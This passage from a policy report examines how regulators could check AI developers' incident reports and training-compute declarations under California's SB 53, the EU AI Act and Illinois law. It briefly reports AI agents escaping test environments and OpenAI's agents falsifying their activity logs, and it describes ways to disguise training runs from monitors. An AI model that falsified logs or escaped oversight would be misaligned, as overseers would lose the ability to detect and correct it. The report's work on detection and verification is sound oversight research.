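The European Commission has much stronger powers than Cal OES. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can request access to the source code and appoint independent experts to help with the evaluation.

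A provider risks a fine if it ignores a request or sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that leaves out one requested document is therefore in breach, even if every document it sent is genuine. But whether a reply is complete depends on what officials asked for. If they ask for "serious incidents" between July and September, the company decides which were serious. It has much less room to choose if they ask for every incident ticket that staff placed in the two highest severity grades. To ask for that, officials must know how the company grades its tickets, so it would be sensible to request the grading rules first.

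The Commission's powers are weaker for models that a company keeps for its own staff, because most of the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

Cal OES can receive, review and share incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand documents, question staff, order an audit or impose a fine. An official who doubts a nil return can write to the developer, but the developer can decline to answer. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments issue investigative subpoenas on subjects within their jurisdiction. Cal OES might claim that power, but a developer could argue that an office whose main job under SB 53 is to receive reports has no investigation to conduct.

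The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, as he did to OpenAI, and only he can sue for penalties. However, SB 53 does not expressly entitle him to see the quarterly summaries, so he may not know what they contain. The office that holds the summaries may be unable to demand the records behind them.

These limits support ARI's complaint that SB 53 lacks systematic verification. *Trust but Verify* also treats the act as unfinished and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It warns that early decisions, such as how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

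### Independent audits

Illinois's yearly compliance audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's act also has rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publishing the results, as summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

An Illinois auditor could test whether a developer's quarterly summaries are complete by searching the company's files for every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and matching each one to a summary. An assessment with no summary would probably be a breach.

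California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them. Governor Newsom signed two acts on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a check on SB 53 filings should qualify.

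SB 813 states that it does not require developers to undergo audits, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier draft would also have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called a California-specific framework premature.

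Companies have a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes it relevant, though not conclusive, that an audit took place. But the state may learn little from a voluntary audit. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give a signed report to the audited company. Under SB 813, designated organisations must report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what their audits found.

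Newsom has since told state agencies to bring both acts into effect faster. The recommendations he published in November would go much further and make independent testing compulsory.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor can check that a filing is correct by looking for company records that support its statements. To check that it is complete, the auditor picks events from the records and sees whether the filing includes them. A nil return lists no events, so the auditor has to start from the records.

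Four kinds of record would be especially useful:

- Incident tickets are the entries that staff open when something goes wrong. The auditor would read how staff classified each ticket and why they closed it. Gaps in the numbering need an explanation, as do tickets that someone downgraded just before the filing date.
- Monitoring alerts are automatic warnings, for example that an agent has tried to reach the internet from a closed test. An alert with no ticket may mean that nobody investigated it.
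- Training-job logs record which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. They could reveal a training run that a company left out of its report, or a period in which agents ran without monitoring.
- Risk-committee papers show what senior staff knew. If the minutes for August discuss an escaped agent and the return for that quarter reports nothing, the auditor can ask who decided that the escape didn't count.

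The auditor also has to check whether the records are accurate. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity logs during the July attack, so an auditor who read only those logs could have missed what the agents did. Logs on a separate system that the agents can't alter are much better evidence.

A large developer may generate more alerts than anyone could read, so the auditor would have to take a sample. If k of the alerts concern reportable events and the auditor draws a fraction f of all the alerts at random, the chance of drawing at least one reportable event is approximately:

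P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer closed 10,000 alerts as harmless in a quarter, but five were reportable. If the auditor reads 300 alerts, or 3 per cent, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to read about 4,500 alerts.

An auditor who knows which alerts to focus on can do far better. Suppose 600 of the alerts came from agents trying to leave their test environments, and all five reportable events were among them. A sample of 300 from that group would catch at least one about 97 per cent of the time. But it would miss any event that the monitoring software had filed under another heading, so part of the sample should still come from the other 9,400.

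An auditor who finds nothing reportable in a random sample cannot rule out reportable cases among the remaining records. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size gives an upper limit on the share of all records that are reportable, with 95 per cent confidence. If the auditor finds nothing reportable in 300 alerts, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 of the 10,000, but a company that files a nil return claims there were none. The auditor should therefore report the sample size and how they chose the sample, rather than simply certify the return as true.

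Sampling alerts also can't reveal events that set off no alert. To look for those, the auditor could read the full activity logs of randomly chosen agent runs, or stage harmless escapes.

### Who pays the auditor

Evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)).

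SB 813 deals with only part of the problem. A designated organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses at a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report but doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this arrangement with the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes paying evaluators from a common fund financed by companies and governments, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The fund would help most if developers also lost the right to choose their evaluators, because a developer that can choose can still reward leniency with more work, even if the fund pays for it.

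Future employment creates a similar conflict. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. The rule may have been weakened because few people have the right skills. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so this doesn't suggest bias in it, but it shows how often experts in this field move between companies, research and government.

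AB 1405 provides some discipline for auditors. People can report an auditor's misconduct through the register, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

Critics disagree about whether compulsory audits would be better than voluntary ones. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may stage tests to reassure the public without wanting to find problems, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which can make it harder for assessors to persuade a company to make deeper changes. His point is a good one for audits that aim to improve a company's safety culture, but it matters less for checking a nil return, because the auditor mainly needs access to the records and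 can work without the company's enthusiasm.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company over a long period. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary, like the outside audits the two companies promised under the White House accord. Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should make embedded evaluators compulsory, and the state's November recommendations call for mandatory, continuing third-party oversight.

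For nil returns, the main advantage of embedding someone in the company is that they could hear about an agent's escape on the day it happens, before anyone has decided how to classify it. A yearly auditor may read the ticket ten months after staff closed it. The disadvantage is that after months among the company's staff, the embedded person may come to share their view of which events are trivial.

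The usefulness of these evaluators will depend on what they may see and publish. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a legal requirement for independent evaluators, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would receive its unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and could question the developer. They would then publish a review stating whether the report's analysis was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with its conclusions. They could not disclose trade secrets, but they could publicly criticise the developer's conduct during the review.

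The freedom to publish is the best part of the proposal. But the rights of access are better suited to reviewing the company's risk analysis than to checking its incident reports, because they do not expressly include tickets or monitoring logs. An evaluator could read the risk report, test the model thoroughly and still not know that an agent had escaped in July.

In a letter published in September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. That access should include incident records, and it would prevent limits like those OpenAI placed on the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack.

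### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are especially good at revealing omissions, because an employee who knows about an unreported incident can expose it without anyone having to subpoena or sample company records.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses information about catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can sue a company that retaliates and ask a court to stop the retaliation, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Developers must set up an internal channel for raising concerns and tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. Covered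 employees' reports to the state are exempt from the public records law, which helps protect their identities.

In July 2025, the bill still protected employees and contractors of large developers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards.

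The narrower definition includes the people most likely to know about risk assessments and decisions on whether to report an incident. But staff in other jobs may be the first to notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster might find an agent on a server it should not have been able to reach. A contractor might read the agent's logs. SB 53 gives the engineer no special protection unless the job includes managing such risks, and it doesn't protect the contractor.

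Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects any employee who tells a government agency about what the employee reasonably believes is a breach of the law, however, so "illusion" is too strong a word for ordinary employees' protection. An engineer who knows that the company hid a reportable incident should be able to rely on it. The serious gap is in reporting lawful practices that create a catastrophic risk, where covered employees are protected but other engineers may not be. Contractors generally can't rely on section 1102.5.

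A compulsory nil return would narrow this gap. If a developer had to declare every escape and falsely declared none, an employee who reported an escape would also be reporting a breach of the law.

Illinois's act also creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster. Whistleblower laws can't help if nobody at the company noticed the event, or if the few people who did would be easy to identify. An authority should therefore treat a lack of staff complaints as only weak evidence that a nil return is true.

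### Comparing promises with conduct

Outsiders can't examine confidential filings, but they can compare a developer's published safety framework with the documents it publishes when it releases a model. This comparison is worthwhile because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used this method to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The framework required safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s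 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

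The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

The admission of ambiguity would make it harder for the state to prove that OpenAI had broken a clear promise. But if a developer can settle the meaning of its framework in the same document that announces a release, the framework does little to constrain that release. If the clarification narrowed the set of models that needed safeguards, OpenAI's critics could also argue that it was a material change to the framework, and SB 53 requires developers to publish and explain such changes.

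Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has not publicly settled which reading is right, so other developers don't know how strictly it will hold them to their wording.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders found an apparent mismatch within days by reading public documents. They couldn't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because the answer depended partly on OpenAI's internal expert judgement, and OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. An auditor could at least have read the full test results and asked the experts how they reached their conclusion. More specific frameworks would also help outsiders, because anyone can check whether a company kept a promise to publish the results of a named test before release, while a promise to apply appropriate safeguards can easily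 lead to disputes like this one.

### Penalties and deterrence

The maximum fines differ widely. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the EU maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

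The penalty clause in California's SB 53 also excludes smaller frontier developers, although they must report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenue of $400 million that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under the law.

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if the expected fine for hiding an event is larger than the gain from hiding it:

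p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority detects the concealment and wins its case, F is the fine and G is the gain.

Suppose the developer with $10 billion in revenue expects that reporting an incident would delay a product and cost it 1 per cent of one week's revenue. Hiding the incident would then save it about $1.9 million. A single $1 million fine can't deter this developer even if detection is certain. To deter it, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 64 per cent at New York's higher rate of $3 million, but only about 0.6 per cent at the EU maximum.

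Each check in this section raises p, the chance of detection, and combining them raises it further. Suppose an audit has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden incident, a whistleblower 20 per cent and an outside comparison 10 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90), or about 50 per cent. The expected fine in California would then be about $500,000, still well below the gain from hiding the incident.

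Nil returns could also increase F. If a developer had to confirm in each quarterly return that its earlier ones were still correct, hiding an incident would mean repeating the falsehood every quarter. After four false returns, the maximum fine would be $4 million if a court treated each return as a separate violation. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would then be $2 million, just above the $1.9 million gain.

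The formula leaves out consequences that may matter more to a company than the fine. A developer caught hiding an incident could lose customers, staff and government contracts, and might face a much broader lawsuit, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. These consequences probably deter large developers more than SB 53's penalties do, but they are less predictable and depend on the public finding out. If a developer settled quietly over a confidential filing, it might lose little beyond the fine.

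California could raise its maximum fine to a percentage of revenue, as the EU has done. The heavier fines should apply to concealment and to switching off monitoring, not to having an incident. If developers faced the same penalty for an incident they reported promptly and honestly as for one they hid, a larger fine would give them a stronger reason to hide it.

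## Checking training reports against computing power

A training run above 10^26 operations is easier to check from outside than an incident or a safety test, because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks. Chip sellers, power companies and data centre owners each know about part of that use. An authority can use their information to estimate how much computing a developer could have done, and compare the estimate with the developer's report.

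*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into two tasks, which correspond to correctness and completeness. The first is to confirm that the declared computing took place as described. The second is to confirm that there was no other large-scale computing, in data centres the authority knows about or in hidden ones. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the two the authority checks less well.

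### An illustrative account

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

operations performed = chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The share of the peak is called utilisation. Take an invented cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that runs at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

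If the developer reports one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, about 1.9 × 10^26 remain unexplained. That is enough for an unreported run well above the threshold, but the developer might instead have used the rest of the cluster to answer customers' questions.

The result depends heavily on utilisation, the hardest of the four numbers to establish. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware, and developers commonly achieve about 50 per cent in training.

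| Utilisation | Total operations in 90 days | Left after the reported run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.4 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

If its chips run at less than about 28 per cent efficiency, the cluster lacks the capacity for a second run above the threshold. A developer hiding such a run therefore has a reason to understate its chips' efficiency to officials.

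Baker and colleagues describe one method that counts chip-hours, which are easier to measure than operations. The cluster in the example provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the reported run accounts for about 83 million. If the developer claimed 20 per cent utilisation, the same run would seem to account for 167 million, and the developer could use the extra 83 million chip-hours to hide a second run of the same size.

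To prevent this, the official can assume that every reported run was efficient, but this creates false alarms. If an honest developer achieved 30 per cent efficiency and the official assumed 50, about 44 million chip-hours would look unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the efficiency achievable on similar clusters, and even helping inefficient companies to reach it.

Repeated calculations cause another mismatch. During training, chips often redo a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result. An estimate from sensors includes the repeats, but the usual formula based on parameters and tokens leaves them out, so an honest developer can report a lower figure than the sensor estimate.

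### Service or a second run

The totals can't show whether the remaining 1.9 × 10^26 operations went to customers or to a hidden run. Several records could:

| Record | If the chips served customers | If they trained an unreported model |
|---|---|---|
| Job schedules | Many separate jobs that grow and shrink with demand | One job that holds thousands of chips for weeks |
| Customer usage and bills | Enough text to explain the computing | Far too little text |
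| Network traffic | Steady traffic between the cluster and the outside world | Heavy traffic between chips, with little going outside |
| Stored files | Copies of models that already exist | Successive snapshots of a model whose weights keep changing |

An official can use simple arithmetic to test the explanation that the chips were serving customers. If the developer's main model has 400 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter for each token, 1.9 × 10^26 operations would process about 240 trillion tokens, or 2.6 trillion a day. The true number could be lower, because chips often run at lower utilisation when they serve customers. But if the developer billed customers for only a hundredth of that amount, it would need to explain the difference.

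The developer might have a good explanation, because its own staff and agents also use its models without being billed. The official would then need internal usage logs, which the developer can edit much more easily than bills that customers also hold.

### What authorities check now

The abandoned US proposal covered both training runs and large clusters, so the Commerce Department could have attempted this kind of account. But Ansari found in April 2026 that the US, the EU and the UK all lacked an independent technical check on the computation developers reported. All three also lacked a technical way to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run, or that they had not avoided a threshold through distillation or by splitting up a run.

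Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling computing hardware, and rates each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Most of the methods authorities could use now involve existing business records, physical inspection or administrative rules. Those that would give the strongest proof, such as meters inside chips, still need years of research.

### Chip sales and inventories

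The number of chips a developer has sets an upper limit on its computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would begin with companies' declarations, inspections or records from chip factories. They would then use cameras or features inside the chips to confirm that they stay in place. They think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the relevant generations as of 2023.

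An inventory can be too low if a company buys through intermediaries, rents chips or smuggles them, and too high if some of the chips are broken or still in boxes. Ansari gives no error rate for chip registries. An inventory that missed a few hundred chips would still be useful, because at the speed and utilisation in the example, a developer would need about 32,000 unlisted chips to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days. But if the developer could wait a year, it would need only about 8,000.

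Customs data and export controls already give governments some information about chip sales. A full registry is still a proposal, though Ansari considers it achievable in the near term. Another proposal is to check a chip's location by having it answer coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

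### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, whose billing records show who the customer is, which chips they used and for how long, and often how much power and network capacity the work took. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that providers could probably use these records to estimate how much computing a customer did and to recognise large training runs, without reading the customer's code or data.

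Computing providers' records of customer use are the best evidence available today, because providers already collect them and have a commercial reason to get them right. President Biden's rescinded executive order would have used them by requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers whose computing use reached frontier scale.

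The main weakness is that no provider sees a customer's use of other providers. A developer could divide a 10^26-operation run among five providers, and each would see only 2 × 10^25 operations. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold. That would help only if someone added up the totals across providers.

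Some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do, so the record-keeper is not independent. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself. This would close the legal gap, but the developer would still control the records used to check its reports.

### Power and satellite data

If each chip in the example drew 1.4 kilowatts (an invented but plausible figure), including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster would draw 140 megawatts. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. The example cluster would draw more than 900 times as much, enough that its power company would certainly notice.

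Data centres already have electricity meters, which can show that a site was busy in a month when its owner claimed it was idle. Meter readings are a much less reliable measure of how many operations the site ran because, as Baker and colleagues explain, the energy needed for each operation varies with the type of calculation, the speed of the chip and the cooling. A monthly total also can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

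Satellites can show new buildings and power equipment, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. Inspectors can use such images to decide where to go, but not to determine what the computers inside are doing. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement to stronger methods, and Ansari gives no error rate for them.

### Recognising training from its physical signs

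Workload classification means working out what kind of job a chip is doing from signs such as its power use and temperature. It would help answer the central question in the example, whether the unexplained computing was training or service. Researchers published three tests of it in 2026, each measuring at a different point.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, taken once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips working together. The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs when the software had not seen that kind of disguise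 before.

If 100,000 chips were all serving customers and the software judged each one separately, it could falsely flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. An authority would therefore have to look for groups of chips that the software flagged together for days.

A bigger problem is that the developer's own software reads and passes on these measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running a hidden job. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip, where the operator's software can't alter the signal. From five-second recordings, their system distinguished training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

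The clearest sign of training was the brief drop in power use when training updates a model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect mixed small updates into ordinary use of the model. A system trained on the other three disguises caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an added rule to check for the drop in power use. This method is close to a working prototype, but only for one chip. An authority would need to install many probes and prevent tampering.

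A meter on the whole building would be far easier to install and guard. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Customers' requests start and finish at different times and normally produce no such rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run.

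Those recordings came from a computer model of a data centre, and the part that simulates serving customers has not been checked against real measurements. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from a whole day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one or two per thousand data centres.

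They also tested eight disguises, and only one, which varies the amount of work in each training step, often hid training from the software. Its strongest form hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, though a day of monitoring still detected 87 per cent of the runs. In an experiment with a small model, this disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, hiding the equivalent of a 10^26 run would take about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which is all the computing left over in the example. Accounting and power monitoring therefore work well together, because avoiding one makes it harder to avoid the other.

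A building meter has limitations. It detects a regular rhythm, so a company that processes large batches of documents on a fixed cycle could set it off. It can't count operations, so it can't show which side of a threshold a run fell on. In the example, the run the developer did report would also trigger the alarm. The meter would be most informative at a site the developer had declared was only for serving customers.

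### Signed logs and sealed records

The strongest evidence would come from records that chips make automatically and developers can't alter. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this in 2023. As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot. Inspectors would later examine the logs of some of the chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that matched the hashes.

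Inspectors would need to examine only a few chips. A hidden 10^26 run in the example would occupy about a third of the cluster for 90 days, so if inspectors picked ten chips at random, they would have a 98 per cent chance of choosing at least one used in the run. An auditor looking for five reportable alerts among 10,000 would have a much harder search.

This assumes that nobody can disable the logs or invent a training history to fit them. To test a history, inspectors could repeat the training between two randomly chosen snapshots and see whether they got the same result. Baker and colleagues list ways to cheat, such as code that appears to train a model but loads weights prepared earlier. They propose defences, including a random order for the training data, but researchers have done only limited testing of them. Inspectors would also have to repeat the training on computers that both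 sides trust.

Nobody has deployed such logs for regulation, so their error rate hasn't been measured. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an operator might be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

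*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all data entering and leaving a data centre. Unlike the previous proposal, this would not require changes to the chips. The authority would receive only the hashes, so it could not read customers' messages. It could later request the data behind a random sample of hashes and have a secure facility check whether the declared work had produced that data. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

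In the example, the gateway could show that customers received the text the developer claimed to have sent them. It would not directly prevent a secret training run, but it would make the resulting model hard to get out of the building unnoticed. The gateway is only a design so far, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device.

### Combining the evidence

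Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. Each could in principle cover both declared and undeclared computing, so a developer would have to defeat all six. The three that depend on people could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect developers could get around the three technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

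The scheme was designed for rival governments that might go to great lengths to deceive one another. A domestic authority dealing with a handful of companies could start with a simpler check. It could ask each large developer to list its chips and rented chip-hours every quarter, and to state how it divided them between training models and serving them to users. It could then compare the list with suppliers' and cloud providers' records. This needs no new technology, but it does need a legal power to demand the records, which the European Commission has for models on the EU market and Cal OES apparently lacks.

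### Limits

Developers can spread a training run across sites in different countries. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models. If they can, a developer could do most of a run outside California, where a count of the state's chips would not detect it.

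Computation after the initial training is a growing problem for these checks. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and then learns from the better ones. Writing these answers looks much like serving customers, so a classifier could label it as customer use even where the law counts it as training. Ansari warns that the physical signs of training and ordinary use may become harder to tell apart.

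Privacy is a reasonable objection to the more detailed checks. Job schedules and network records can reveal a developer's methods, unreleased products and customers' activities. An authority can limit this exposure by starting with totals and asking for details only when the totals are inconsistent. Hashes and secure facilities would also help, once they exist. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold a count of chip-hours, which a cloud provider already has for each customer.

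Even a perfect account would show only how a developer had used its computers. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers would need access to a customer's code and data to tell whether it had run a particular safety evaluation. Safety tests also use too little computing power to notice. A large one might take 20,000 chip-hours, less than 0.01 per cent of the cluster's total in the example, while the uncertainty about utilisation is tens of millions of chip-hours. To find out whether the test took place, an official still has to ask for the results and talk to the people who ran it.
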